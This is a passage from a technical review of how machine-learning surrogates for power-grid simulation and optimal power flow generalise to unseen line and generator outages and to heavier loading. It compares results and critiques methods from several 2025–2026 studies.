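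The model receives the resistances and reactances of the equivalent network rather than the number of the lost line, so a new outage appears as new values of the same inputs. Three equivalent lines between three generators have six such values, and even a linear function of six inputs has seven coefficients. Four networks are too few to determine them, so many different functions fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for a fifth network.

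A new location alone does not necessarily increase a model's error. Bhattacharva and Bagchi tested their baseline Fourier operator on short circuits on four lines that had none in the training data. Its mean relative error was 0.051, the same as for normally loaded cases in a random split, where the test lines also appear in training. However, their model receives the first moments of the response as input, which Arowolo's does not, and they have not yet tested it on line outages.

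The choice of held-out lines could also have affected the result. *Meta-model Neural Process for Probabilistic Power Flow under Varying N-1 System Topologies* (2025), which covers steady-state surrogates, reports that losing the line between buses 9 and 4 on a nine-bus grid pushes voltage below its permitted limits and produces the largest prediction error, although that line isn't the most heavily loaded in the ring. If Arowolo's held-out pair included an unusually severe outage, some of the error would come from the outage's severity rather than its novelty. The team tested only one of the 15 ways to hold out two of the six lines. Their description of the plot also mentions only one cluster of outside cases, though two held-out lines should produce two. Severity alone seems unlikely to explain a 400-fold increase, but repeating the test for all 15 pairs would take little compute and would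 show how much the choice of lines matters.

### Fine-tuning on 100 new cases

Arowolo and colleagues then simulated 100 cases from outside the training range and continued training the model. They mixed the new cases with the original 10,000, because training on only a few new cases can make a network less accurate on the old ones. The extra training took 10,000 steps, compared with a million for the original model.

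For line outages, the largest frequency error fell by a factor of about 100. From a starting error of 0.02, the new error would be roughly 0.0002, close to the error on the four familiar networks. If the new cases were split evenly between the two lines, about 50 simulations per network were enough for this improvement.

For larger power changes, fine-tuning narrowed the spread of the errors but left the model slightly worse overall. Arowolo and colleagues suggest the cause is double descent, a pattern in which a network's performance gets worse before it improves as the data or the network grows. They acknowledge that this is a guess, and the experiment does not test it. The model may instead have already been fairly accurate on larger changes, with 100 new cases in a training set of 10,100 being too few to improve it. Fine-tuning on 300 or 1,000 new cases would help distinguish these explanations.

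Simulating the new cases and fine-tuning took 46 seconds, about as long as 230 runs of the solver. Building the original model took about 95 times as long. The model processes 1,000 cases together in 0.63 seconds, or 0.00063 seconds each. (The paper prints 0.0063, but only the smaller number fits its claim of a speedup of more than 300 times.)

Even at that speed, the corrected break-even point of about 22,000 runs is high for a model that works on only four networks, as it amounts to about 5,500 starting states for each of the four outages.

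### Would the operator have known which cases to add?

Arowolo and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning is practical because it requires examples of the new cases, and an operator who knew the full range of possible disturbances could have included them in the original training set. They add that in a large grid, nobody can sample every possible network or know which ones to choose.

This argument is convincing for an unexpected outage, because there is no time to simulate 100 cases in the first seconds after it. It also holds for a planner who wants to check one unusual outage at one load level, because running the solver once takes much less computation than fine-tuning.

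This argument is weaker when the operator learns of a change after the original training but before using the model. If a line will be out for repairs for a month, for example, the operator knows which line it is and may want to simulate thousands of operating conditions without it. On the nine-bus grid, fine-tuning saves computing time overall after about 230 of those runs. On a real grid, a single run may take two minutes, so 100 new cases would take more than three hours on one machine but only two minutes on 100 machines.

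Fine-tuning a model on only the networks that actually arise is more practical than including every possible outage in the initial training data. For a grid with 1,000 components, covering all 499,500 pairs of losses at 50 cases per network would take about 25 million solver runs.

Jolotia and Pareek (2026) already take this approach with steady-state surrogates in *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*. They trained a surrogate to predict voltages and generator outputs in a rescaled form. For each new network, they solve a few hundred cases and use the mean and covariance of the results to convert the predictions back into physical units, without changing the surrogate's weights. On grids of 30, 118 and 300 buses with one or two lines out, this reduced the overall error by a factor of 6 to 28. However, the method still needs solved cases for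 every new network, so it helps no more than fine-tuning does when the network changes unexpectedly.

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning DynGridFM, a dynamic surrogate, on 64 trajectories from a new grid gave about the same accuracy as training from scratch on 128. This is a useful but modest reduction in the number of simulations needed, and moving to a new grid is a bigger change than losing a line.

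Training on some outages can also improve a model's results on outages it has not seen. *PFΔ* (2025), a benchmark for steady-state surrogates, tested this by adding single outages to training data from the intact grid. Every model improved on both single and double outages, although none balanced power as accurately as a conventional solver. Arowolo's model was trained on only four outages, which gave it little basis for learning the general effects of losing a line.

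### How far the result carries

The grid is very small, which could exaggerate the effect of an outage. Losing any line opens the ring and forces power to take the longer path around it, whereas a large grid usually offers many other paths. Steady-state evidence suggests that size is not the whole explanation, since Jolotia and Pareek found that surrogates trained on the intact grid became 10 to 100 times less accurate after an unseen line outage, even with 300 buses.

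Arowolo and colleagues tested one architecture and suggest graph neural networks, which take the grid's connections as input, as a promising alternative. Jolotia and Pareek tested a graph neural network on steady-state problems, and its accuracy fell about as much as that of the other designs even though they gave it the changed network. But they had trained it on only one network, so its training data had no examples of how a change in the connections affects the answer.

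The transformer in *Universal Transient Stability Analysis*, a different kind of dynamic surrogate, did better on a related test. It was trained on single short circuits on a grid with 39 buses and ten generators. Its mean squared error for rotor angles was 0.137 on new single faults, 0.163 on double faults and 0.154 on triple faults. The errors of two older recurrent designs roughly doubled or tripled, according to the paper's tables (its text gives increases of 13 and 30 times). But the transformer is given the first 1.3 seconds of the actual trajectory, while Arowolo's model gets only the initial state. The multiple faults are also short circuits that strike several lines at once and then clear, not necessarily leaving the grid with fewer lines. The result shows that a model given the start of the response can handle some unfamiliar disturbances, but not whether it can handle unseen outages,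 which is the harder question.

The newest work on the nine-bus grid doesn't answer this question either. Miguel and colleagues leave tests on new networks and new types of disturbance to future work.

The power test also simplifies the physics by leaving out governors with limited reserve. Instead, damping makes up for the missing power in proportion to the fall in frequency, without any upper limit. The three damping coefficients add up to about 121.5, and the generators initially produce 3.18 units of power. By a rough calculation, cutting that power by 60% lowers frequency by 1.6%, or nearly 1 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, and cutting it by 30% lowers frequency by half as much. A model that has learned this proportional relationship from small changes can extend it to larger ones. The experiment leaves out the sharp bend in this relationship that occurs on a real grid once the reserve runs out.

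All the test cases are also stable. Arowolo and colleagues warn that the outage errors could lead to wrong conclusions about security, but because the grid always survives, a wrong conclusion about stability can only be a false alarm. The more dangerous mistake, predicting that the grid survives when it collapses, could not occur in these tests.

None of the tests includes a generator trip, which is both a large power change and an unseen outage. A generator whose power falls by 70% stays connected, so the grid keeps that generator's inertia and voltage support.

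## What happens when the grid is more heavily loaded than in training?

Arowolo and colleagues' model performed well on larger power changes, but in all their tests the grid started close to the same state and stayed stable. A grid that is already heavily loaded when a disturbance occurs can respond very differently, even if its components and equations are the same.

The single generator that Schlegel and colleagues modelled tolerates a smaller jump in turbine power when it is already heavily loaded. As the first section showed, its turbine power can jump from 0.4 units to about 1.63, a rise of about 1.23, before it loses synchronism. If it already delivers 1.2 units, the same formula allows a jump of only about 0.65. A jump of 0.8 would therefore make the generator lose synchronism at the heavier load but not at the lighter one.

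Small swings change too. Without damping, their frequency is

(1/2π) · √((πf₀/H) · (|E||V|/X) · cos δ₀)

where δ₀ is the rotor angle before the disturbance. A heavier load means a larger angle and a smaller cosine, so the rotor swings more slowly. For this machine, one swing takes 1.0 second at 0.4 units and 1.4 seconds at 1.8 units. A surrogate trained only at light load has no examples of the slower swing or the smaller margin.

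### Short circuits on a heavily loaded grid

The most direct dynamic evidence comes from Bhattacharva and Bagchi, who simulated short circuits on their 48-generator grid. Most cases start at normal load, and a smaller set starts on a heavily loaded grid and contains nearly all the unstable outcomes. They divided the cases into training and test sets in three ways, with 200 test cases each time:

- **Unseen lines.** The test faults strike four lines that have no faults in the training set. All the test cases are stable and at normal load.
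- **Unseen load.** The test faults again strike lines with none in training, but this time the heavily loaded cases fall in the test set. They cluster on a few lines, so the training set contains none. This is the test set from the first section, with 159 normal and 41 heavily loaded cases.
- **Random split.** Lines and load levels from the test set also appear in training. The test set has 189 normal and 11 heavily loaded cases.

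The researchers set the rule for choosing the unseen-load split before they had any results, so they could not have picked one that exaggerated the effect.

Five trained variants of the Fourier neural operator each had a mean relative error of about 0.05 on unseen lines. On the 41 heavily loaded cases, their errors were between 0.83 and 0.86, not much better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Errors this large are roughly what to expect from a model that has learned only swings that come back. When a rotor runs away, its true angle soon becomes much larger than anything in the training data, and the error is then nearly as large as the angle itself.

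Instability probably doesn't explain the whole error. If the standard variant had an error of exactly 1 on each of the 31 unstable cases, its error on the ten stable cases would average about 0.32, more than three times its error on the normal cases in the same test set. This is only an illustration, because errors can exceed 1 and Bhattacharva and Bagchi do not report the ten stable cases separately.

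The unfamiliar lines also account for little of the increase in error. Normal cases in the unseen-load split have an error of about 0.09, compared with 0.05 in the other two splits, so these lines may be somewhat harder to predict, but heavy load multiplies the error by more than nine.

In the random split, where training includes some heavily loaded cases, the error on such cases fell to between 0.17 and 0.22. This range is rough because it comes from only 11 test cases, and it is still three to four times the error at normal load. About 30 heavily loaded training cases may have been enough to cut the error by a factor of four or five. The unseen-load split leaves no such cases for training, so the 41 in its test set may be nearly all there were, which would leave the random split about 30 to train on.

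Bhattacharva and Bagchi do not give the load level of the heavily loaded cases, so their results cannot show how far above normal load a model stays usable. The load is also constant until the short circuit, so the experiment does not directly test a load step. Other recent work varies conditions other than load. *LLaTSA* (2026), a dynamic surrogate that predicts rotor angles, holds out triple contingencies and a 40% share of renewable generation.

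### Better at normal load, worse at heavy load

The five variants differ in how they represent the generators. The operator splits a trajectory into oscillations over time and patterns across the generators. The standard version arranges the 48 generators around a ring in numerical order and uses waves around the ring as its patterns. This is an odd choice because generator 17 may not be near generators 16 and 18.

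The swing equations suggest better patterns. For small swings, they reduce to

M · d²δ/dt² = −L · δ + p

where M contains the generators' inertias, L describes how strongly the network couples them, and p is the power driving each machine. The eigenvectors of M^(−1/2) · L · M^(−1/2) are the patterns in which the generators naturally swing, from all of them moving together to a few moving against their neighbours.

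Real swings are not small, and the coupling changes with load, so Bhattacharva and Bagchi also let training adjust the patterns. They start from the physical patterns U₀ and rotate them:

U = exp(W − Wᵀ) · U₀

Here W is a 48-by-48 matrix that the model learns. If W is zero, the patterns don't change. For any W, the result is a rotation, so the patterns stay perpendicular to one another.

The table gives mean relative errors for the standard variant, a variant with learned patterns, and one whose patterns come from the physics and the training data but stay fixed during training.

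| Test cases | Standard | Fixed patterns | Learned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen lines, normal load | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| Random split, normal load | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| Random split, heavy load | 0.174 | 0.218 | 0.182 |
| Unseen-load split, normal load | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Unseen-load split, heavy load | 0.833 | 0.828 | 0.861 |

Learning the patterns reduced the error by about 10% in the first two rows. However, the learned variant did worse than both of the others on all 41 heavily loaded cases in the last row. Because ten of those cases were stable, Bhattacharva and Bagchi conclude that unfamiliar loading, rather than instability, causes the worse results.

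That explanation of the ranking seems right, but the ranking matters little in practice because an operator could not use a prediction with an error of either 0.83 or 0.86. Leaving heavily loaded cases out of training hurt accuracy far more than any choice of patterns did.

The trade-off was examined by scaling one trained model's rotation by a factor t, from 0 (the physical patterns) to 1 (the learned ones), with all its other weights fixed. As t increased, the error fell steadily at normal load and rose steadily at heavy load, so no intermediate value was best for both.

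The first half of this result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the other weights had adapted to the fully rotated patterns and undoing the rotation would probably reduce accuracy at normal load anyway. The second half is more convincing, because accuracy at heavy load improved even though the weights no longer matched the patterns. Removing the rotation lowered the heavy-load error from 0.879 to 0.850, closing 56% of the gap to the fixed variant. The rest of the gap must come from the other weights. This test used a single training run, but retraining the model with a restricted rotation closed a similar 59% in a related experiment with three runs.

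Averaging the learned and fixed variants brought the heavy-load error back to 0.835. The disagreement between them is more useful than their average, because it can be used to flag cases that are unlike the training data.

### Crossing from stable to unstable

Schlegel and colleagues studied instability on its own, with one generator and a known stability threshold. They trained a DeepONet, a Fourier neural operator and a neural ODE, each on 8,000 trajectories that were either all stable or 20% unstable. The models received the first 0.2 seconds of the response and predicted the movement from 0.3 to 3.1 seconds.

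In the test, the generator started at 0.4 units of power, within the training data's range of starting powers from 0 to 2 units. The team varied the size of the jump in turbine power from below the threshold to above it. The models trained only on stable cases failed above the threshold, even though they were given the opening of the actual response.

With unstable cases in the training data, all three designs captured the runaway, but two became less accurate on stable cases. Only the DeepONet remained about as accurate on them as before. Bhattacharva and Bagchi's models show no such loss, since their errors at normal load were about the same in the random split as on unseen lines. The number of unstable examples may explain the difference. Schlegel and colleagues made a fifth of the training set unstable, whereas only about 5% of the cases in Bhattacharva and Bagchi's random test set were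 heavily loaded.

The task was also easier than on a real grid. The team capped the rotor angle at π radians, so the angle of a runaway rotor soon becomes constant, which is simpler to learn than an angle that keeps growing. A single machine can lose synchronism in only one way, whereas a grid with many generators can do so in many.

### The nose curve

Neither of these dynamic studies raises the load step by step, so the remaining evidence comes from steady-state surrogate studies that do.

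As load grows, a grid eventually reaches a point beyond which the power flow has no solution. The simplest example is a source with voltage E that supplies a load P through a line with reactance X. If the load draws no reactive power, the voltage V at its end satisfies

V² = (E² ± √(E⁴ − 4X²P²)) / 2

Each load has two voltage solutions, and grids normally operate at the higher one. As the load P increases, the two solutions approach each other, and they meet at P = E²/(2X). For any larger load, the expression under the square root is negative, so no voltage satisfies the equations. A plot of voltage against load is shaped like a nose pointing right, with the loading limit at its tip.

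Voltage is a poor early indicator of how close the load is to its maximum, because it falls slowly at first and then steeply. It is 96.6% of the source voltage at half the maximum load, 84.7% at nine tenths, and 70.7% at the maximum. The last tenth of the load therefore lowers the voltage by 14 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the first half.

A straight line through the voltages at zero load and at half the maximum load the grid can carry would predict a voltage of 93% at the maximum. It would also predict 92.5% at a load 10% above the maximum, where no steady-state voltage exists.

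After a load step past the limit, the grid has no balanced state to settle into. It can also become unstable before reaching the limit, as the single generator does.

Solvers slow down as load approaches the grid's limit. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an optimal power flow for a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid took 24 seconds at normal load and 83 seconds after load rose by less than 10%. A surrogate would therefore save the most time at high load, but training cases can be scarce there, as they were for Zhao and colleagues.

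### Three pretrained models at higher load

Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow and Optimal Power Flow*, raised the load on three models whose developers had pretrained them on many grids:

- GENCO, from Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, predicts power flow. Jolotia and Pareek tested versions fine-tuned on a 118-bus grid.
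- LUMINA, from Jin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, predicts the optimal power flow.
- GridSFM, from Bhan and colleagues, also predicts the optimal power flow.

For each test case, they increased all the loads by the same factor until they reached the limit. For GENCO, that limit is the tip of the nose curve. For the other two, it is the highest load the grid can supply without breaking any operating limit, such as a generator's maximum output. This load can be well below the load at the tip.

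| Model | Test grid | Highest training load | Loading limit | Training load as share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENCO | 118 buses | About 1.25 × base | 2.45–3.43 × base | 36–51% |
| LUMINA | 2,000 buses | 1.01 × base | 1.31 × base | 77% |
| GridSFM | 2,000 buses | 1.20 × base | 1.31 × base | 92% |

The GENCO study focused on bus 44, where voltage is lowest and falls most steeply near the limit in 969 of 1,000 cases. The fine-tuned model predicted this voltage well inside the training range. At higher loads, the true voltage dropped much faster than the predicted one, much as with the straight line above. At the limit, the errors in voltage and power balance were two to three orders of magnitude larger than in the training range. A version fine-tuned on 10,000 cases broke down at 80% of the limit. Without fine-tuning, the model performed poorly at every load.

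These failures are severe, but the test was extreme. The load at the limit was two to nearly three times the highest load in training, and few operators would load a grid that heavily.

The result for LUMINA is more worrying, since the load rose by only about 30% beyond the training range. Jolotia and Pareek compared the model with DC optimal power flow, a simple linear method that ignores reactive power and differences in voltage magnitude. LUMINA's error in the generators' output was 2.5 times smaller than the linear method's at base load, but 16 times larger at the load limit. From 90% of that limit, or about 1.18 times the base load, the solver could not balance the power flow for any of LUMINA's answers.

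LUMINA's training data cover a narrow range of total load. Jin and colleagues used a public dataset with 300,000 solved cases per grid, and Puech and colleagues explain that this dataset scales every load independently by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Because the loads vary independently, the increases and decreases largely cancel out. For 1,000 equal loads, the standard deviation of the total is only about 0.4%. Even millions of cases produced this way would not include an evening when heating raises demand across the whole region.

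Bhan and colleagues avoided this problem by also multiplying all the loads by a common factor. The largest factor was between 1.1 and 1.3 on the four grids for which they list it. To interpret a claim that training covered load changes of 20%, readers therefore also need to know whether the loads changed together.

GridSFM's error in generator output stayed below that of the linear method up to the limit, and the solver could balance its answers up to that point. Its main weakness was reactive power, where the amount by which generators exceeded their limits doubled to 15% of their range.

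Jolotia and Pareek attribute GridSFM's slower decline to its wider training range, which is plausible because the limit was only 9% beyond that range. The scoring also helped GridSFM, because they took only the generator settings from it and had a conventional solver calculate the resulting voltages, whereas they judged GENCO on its own voltages. All three tests show that errors grow once load leaves the training range, but they don't establish which model would fail faster at the same distance from its training data.

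### Training closer to the limit

Puech and colleagues had already tested GENCO near the limit, using the 118-bus cases from *PFΔ*. The average power imbalance at a bus was 0.27 MVA in normal cases and 22 MVA at the limit, about 81 times as high. For comparison, the average bus in the normal cases supplies or draws about 95 MVA.

The size of the increase is misleading, however, because GENCO's error grew by the largest factor but was still the smallest at the limit. The imbalance for GNS-S, an older model in the same comparison, only doubled, but it rose from 35 to 77 MVA.

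Including difficult cases in training helped less than Bhattacharva and Bagchi's dynamic results might suggest. When Puech and colleagues replaced 10% of GENCO's training cases with cases at the limit, accuracy on such cases barely improved. Making half or all of the training set difficult helped more, but the model became less accurate on normal cases. *PFΔ* reports the same problem for earlier models trained only on cases at or near the limit. Part of the reason may be that near the tip of the curve, a tiny difference in load produces a large difference in voltage, however many examples the training set includes.

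Predicting the loading of a heavily loaded line is much easier than predicting the behavior of a heavily loaded grid. On the 2,000-bus Texas grid, with up to two components out of service, only 0.007% of the lines in Puech and colleagues' data carried more than their rated power. GENCO still predicted the loading of lines at 100% to 110% of their rating with an average error of 0.4 percentage points. The power-flow equations don't change when a line passes its rating, which is only a limit on how much heat the line can tolerate. A model can therefore extrapolate from what it learned at slightly lower flows, which it can't do at the tip of the nose curve, the grid's maximum loading point.

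### Answers where no solution exists

GridSFM kept producing dispatches when the load went beyond the limit. At 10% past the limit, generators exceeded their reactive limits by an average of 67% of their range, and the solver found no balanced power flow for 40% of the dispatches. It found one for the other 60% only because this check let generators exceed their limits.

Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, also found that an open release of GridSFM returned answers for scenarios on which conventional solvers failed. They generated 500 scenarios for each of two synthetic grids, Texas and South Carolina, with changes in load, outages and reduced line ratings. Two conventional solvers failed on the same 2 scenarios for Texas and the same 12 for South Carolina, while GridSFM returned an answer for all 1,000.

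This release also estimates whether a solution exists, but the estimate was of little use. With a threshold of 0.5, it flagged none of the Texas scenarios as having no solution, including the two that the solvers could not solve. Without fine-tuning, it flagged all 500 South Carolina scenarios. After fine-tuning on ten cases, it flagged 10 of the 12 South Carolina scenarios that the solver could not solve, but also 311 of the 488 that the solver had solved.

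Kemabonta and colleagues acknowledge that a solver's failure does not prove that no solution exists. Near the limit, solvers sometimes fail on cases that have one. In *PFΔ*'s tests on a mixture of normal and near-limit cases, a standard solver that started every voltage at its nominal value converged on only 65.7% of 118-bus cases and 43.4% of 500-bus cases. When the solver reports that it did not converge, an engineer can try the case again from a better starting point.

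## What has been shown for generator outages a model has not seen?

Very little has been shown for generators that trip during a simulation. No dynamic study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have left one generator's trips out of a surrogate's training data and then tested the surrogate on them, though the literature is scattered and such a study may exist. A few studies simulate trips but include every generator's trip in training. Others start with a generator already out of service, and a larger number solve only for the steady state without it. The steady-state results are the most encouraging but the furthest from a real trip, because they leave out the fall in frequency and the chance that the grid loses synchronism before it reaches a new balance.

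### Generators that trip during the simulation

Zelaya-Arrazabal, Martinez-Lizana and colleagues (2025), in *Permutation-Equivariant Learning for Dynamic Security Assessment of Power System Frequency Response*, come closest. They predict how low frequency falls after a generator trip and when it gets there. Their method writes the change in the grid's average frequency as a sum of exponential terms:

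Δω(t) ≈ γ₁·e^(λ₁t) + γ₂·e^(λ₂t) + …

Each λ is a complex number that sets how fast one pattern of movement oscillates and dies away, and each γ sets how strongly the trip excites that pattern. The team computes the λ values in advance from a linear approximation of the grid's equations for each unit commitment (the choice of which generators run). A neural network predicts only the γ values, using the λ values, the commitment, the tripped generator's number and the missing power as inputs.

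The main test grid has 39 buses and ten generators. The team took 155 commitments, tripped each running generator at 13 levels of output, and kept 9,700 stable cases. They then tested the hybrid model on newly generated dispatches and commitments and compared it with a plain neural network that predicts the nadir directly. The plain network's average error rose from 0.048 Hz on cases like those in training to 0.27 Hz on the new ones. The hybrid's error on the new cases was 0.023 Hz. In August 2019, Britain's frequency first stopped falling only 0.3 Hz above the load-shedding threshold, so an error of 0.27 Hz would have been nearly as large as the margin.

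These results show that the hybrid can handle new combinations of running generators, but not that it can handle a new trip, because all ten generators can trip in training. Testing it on the trip of a held-out generator would also be unfair, because the network receives the tripped generator only as a number, which would give no information about a machine left out of training.

The team also left out unstable trips. On a second grid, with 118 buses, the one published dispatch has 18 generators running. Four of the 18 trips made the grid unstable, and the reported average error of 0.026 Hz covers only the other 14. The excluded trips include the loss of the largest generator, which supplies 805 MW, or 19% of the total. The team may have excluded a larger share of trips on the smaller grid. Its 9,700 stable cases average 4.8 per combination of commitment and output level, but the published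 test dispatches have seven to nine generators running. Unless the training commitments had far fewer, many of the simulated trips were left out of the data.

The physics in the hybrid is also limited, because its formula for the frequency at which the grid settles divides the missing power by the governors' combined response and sets no maximum on the power they can add. It therefore can't reproduce the sharp bend that appears once the reserve runs out.

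Two other recent papers on frequency after a generator trip each consider only one outage, so they do not test how a model handles outages it has not seen. *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (2025) uses a surrogate for the minimum frequency in the 30 seconds after an outage, but the outage is always that of generator 5. *Transient Stability-Constrained OPF* (2025) considers one fixed outage on a Hawaiian test grid, the loss of a generator of up to 87 MW. That study also changed how the test grid treats governor limits, because one standard governor model often let generators greatly exceed their capacity. Training cases simulated with such a model would overstate the available reserve.

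*A Comparative Study on Frequency-Constrained Unit Commitment Approaches in Island Power Systems* (2025) describes a method that labels every operating point with the frequency nadir after each possible outage, so no outage is new to the model. However, its inputs are the lost power and the remaining inertia, governor response and reserve, which would suit a test on new generators much better than a generator's number would. The outage of a generator missing from training would be a new combination of these four quantities, often similar to combinations in the training data. Because the inputs contain no information about location, such a model can't predict voltage problems near the lost machine.

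Miguel and colleagues suggest that their load-change model could also represent generator outages with suitable inputs, but they have not tried it. Measurements from real hardware don't show how a model handles unseen outages either. *Data-Driven Generator Transient Prediction for Digital Twin Decision Support* (2026) forecasts the voltage and frequency of one physical generator, and its authors caution that the results do not extend to different generators or load magnitudes.

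### Generators that are out from the start

Zhao and colleagues probably tested their fine-tuned model on generator outages missing from its training data, though not by design. Their simulations start with a machine missing half the time. The new grid has 48 generators, and the smallest training set for which they highlight a result has 64 cases, about 32 of them with a machine out. If every machine was equally likely to be removed, roughly half of the 48 were never missing in that training set, while the 400 test cases include outages of nearly all of them.

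The published error is a median over all test cases, so it can't show whether the error was larger for outages the model had not seen. Grouping the existing test results by missing generator would give a first answer without new simulations, but only for a grid that had already settled without that generator.

### Steady-state solutions without the generator

*On the robustness of machine-learnt proxies for security constrained optimal power flow*, an earlier study by Popli, Davoodi and colleagues, shows how uneven the effect of a missing generator can be. They used Nordic32, a model of the Swedish transmission grid, which they reduced to 60 buses. Their surrogate predicts the cheapest dispatch that keeps the grid secure after any of 52 possible outages. They trained it with all generators available and tested it with either a 720 MW or a 965 MW generator offline.

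Each of the 23 power sources received an R² score, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The average R² for active power was above 0.937 with the smaller generator offline and below 0.87 with the larger one offline. Both averages include only the 17 sources that scored between 0 and 1. The predictions for the other six were worse than always predicting the average, although one of the six is presumably the offline generator. An operator needs all the outputs at once, so these six matter more than the average over the 17.

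The surrogate's only inputs were the active and reactive loads, which do not indicate whether a generator is missing. The experiment therefore measures how far the best dispatch moves when a generator is lost, but does not test whether a model could adjust if given information about the outage as an input. Requiring every training dispatch to be secure against the loss of either generator did not help, because the surrogate learned only the dispatch that applies before any loss.

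Popli and colleagues found that how researchers sample loads can matter even more. In the simplest sampling, all loads rise and fall together and keep a constant ratio of active to reactive power. A surrogate trained this way predicted the flow on the line from Norway with a typical error of 2 MW on similar cases, but 113 MW when the loads also varied individually. A surrogate trained on individually varying loads did well on cases from the simplest sampling. Wider variation in the ratio of active to reactive power also reduced accuracy more than losing either generator, leaving only 13 of the 23 sources with a score between 0 and 1.

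LUMINA's training data had the opposite fault, because its loads varied only independently. A good training set needs loads that rise and fall together, with individual variation added to each. Without both, a test on missing generators may mostly measure how poorly the training data covers load changes.

More recent surrogates take the changed grid as an input. In *UNION*, Park, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one model on seven grids, varying only the loads, and then tested it on four of them with generators removed. The neural network predicts settings for the remaining generators, and a conventional calculation then solves the power flow of the changed grid. If any limit is still violated, a repair step adjusts the settings. After repair, every case met all operating limits on three of the four grids, as did 70.07% of cases on the fourth, the 118-bus grid.

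Two other surrogates in the same comparison also scored exactly 70.07% on that grid, and Park and colleagues conclude that the repair step was the obstacle, which seems right. The figure is also very close to seven in ten, and the team tested up to ten generator outages per grid, so almost all the failures may come from three particular generators. In that case, an average over outages would poorly predict the result for any single outage.

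The same model did less well when several things changed at once. It produced a balanced power flow for 107 of 116 hourly snapshots of the Korean grid, with real changes in which generators and lines were in service. About 78 of the 116 (67%) also met every limit, compared with 100% for single outages on the same grid. Brief fine-tuning before each snapshot raised that share to about 83%. Most of the original failures to balance occurred because the predicted dispatch left a shortfall larger than one designated generator could cover. A surrogate with a fixed list of 182 generators did much worse because it could not run when more than 182 were in service.

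Training on every outage may not be necessary. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that a model trained without outages predicts most single outages accurately, and that adding a small set of high-impact outages to the training data makes it accurate on many of the others. These results concern only the cost and feasibility of a dispatch.

### Loop-OPF and the solver inside it

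*Loop-OPF* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) has the clearest separation between training and test outages. On each of four grids, it used 22 generator outages and 22 line outages for training, and seven different outages of each kind for testing. It solved the simpler, linear DC version of optimal power flow.

Loop-OPF was compared with two surrogates, a dense network and a graph neural network, that receive the changed grid as an input and predict the dispatch directly. The first number in each cell below is the typical error in generator output, as a percentage of the average output. The second is the worst line overload in each case, as a percentage of the line's rating, averaged over the cases.

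| Grid | Dense network | Graph network | Loop-OPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 buses | 5.4 / 9.9 | 6.2 / 6.2 | 0.003 / <0.001 |
| 1,354 buses | 1.7 / 2.8 | 2.9 / 4.5 | 0.85 / 1.6 |
| 2,869 buses | 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.05 | 0.002 / 0 |
| 9,241 buses | 2.4 / 2.5 | 56 / 17.6 | 0.06 / 0.35 |

The third grid is a weak test, as Chehade and Zhu acknowledge, because its lines are rarely close to their limits.

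Loop-OPF does so well because it is largely a solver. Each layer carries out one step of a standard optimisation algorithm. The step first checks the current dispatch against the power balance and the line limits, and raises a penalty wherever the dispatch violates them. It then adjusts each generator's output, within the generator's limits, according to its cost and the penalties. Loop-OPF repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times.

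The user removes a generator by setting its minimum and maximum output to zero. If the steps then converge, they reach the cheapest dispatch for the new problem, whatever the training data contained. The remaining error comes from stopping early. After 8,192 steps, the typical error was below 0.1 MW on all four grids, including the cases with unseen outages.

Training determines only the two numbers per grid that set the step sizes. In tests without outages, this roughly halved the number of steps needed on the three congested grids. On the 300-bus grid, the trained version needed about 2,048 steps, which take three to four seconds at the published speed. This is clearly faster than the untrained version, but the gain is far smaller than the several-hundred-fold speedups that make surrogates attractive.

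The comparison is weaker evidence about the other two surrogates than the table suggests. Of the 2,000 test cases on each grid, about 500 have no outage, 740 have a line out and 770 have a generator out, and the published errors combine all three. There is also no matching score for the outages used in training. The graph network's 56% error on the largest grid could therefore come from the unfamiliar outages, or the network may never have learned that grid properly.

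Some dynamic surrogates similarly keep a solver, replacing single machines and leaving the network equations unchanged. Simulating a trip then means disconnecting one component, and the solver recalculates the voltages for the rest. But Loop-OPF can correct a poor initial guess because only the final balance matters, whereas a dynamic simulation must also get the path right. A current that is wrong in the first second changes every rotor's speed in the next, and later steps don't correct the error.

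### Estimating the state after a shutdown

Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained neural networks on generator outages and tested them on load increases. On a 14-bus grid, they trained two networks on data from the shutdown of the generator at bus 2, then tested them on system-wide load increases of 40 and 80 MW. On a 118-bus grid, they trained on data from the loss of a 314 MW generator and tested on a load increase of the same size spread over five buses.

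One network learned from the data alone, while the other's training also penalised errors in the currents that follow from its estimated voltages. The second network's average error was 23.5% lower than the first's for the 40 MW increase, 8% lower for 80 MW, and 28% lower on the larger grid. In a companion experiment that trained on a rise in generation and tested on drops in load, the advantage also shrank, from 65% at 40 MW to 33% at 80 MW. These figures only compare the two networks, so they don't show that either was accurate enough to use.

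The extra penalty uses physics only to weight the model's errors on the same training data. It multiplies the voltage error by the matrix that describes the network's lines, so errors in the voltage differences that drive currents count more. It still needs the correct voltages for every training case.

This task is much easier than predicting how the grid responds to a trip. The networks receive the active and reactive power entering or leaving the grid at every bus and return the voltages at the same moment. The measurements already include the effects of the disturbance and the governors' response, and the lines stay the same throughout. In the network equations, losing 314 MW of generation and adding 314 MW of load change the same inputs in similar ways. The networks also calculate each moment separately, so an error at one does not affect the next.

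A dynamic surrogate receives the state before the trip and must predict everything that follows, including the effect of the lost inertia, the response of each remaining governor, and the point at which a relay acts. If a measured power is missing or wrong, a state estimator can check its answer against the other measurements, but a surrogate predicting a hypothetical trip has nothing to check against. Operators would benefit more from a model that trains on load changes and still works for trips than from one that does the reverse, because load changes are common and easy to record, while large trips are rare.

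### A leave-one-generator-out test

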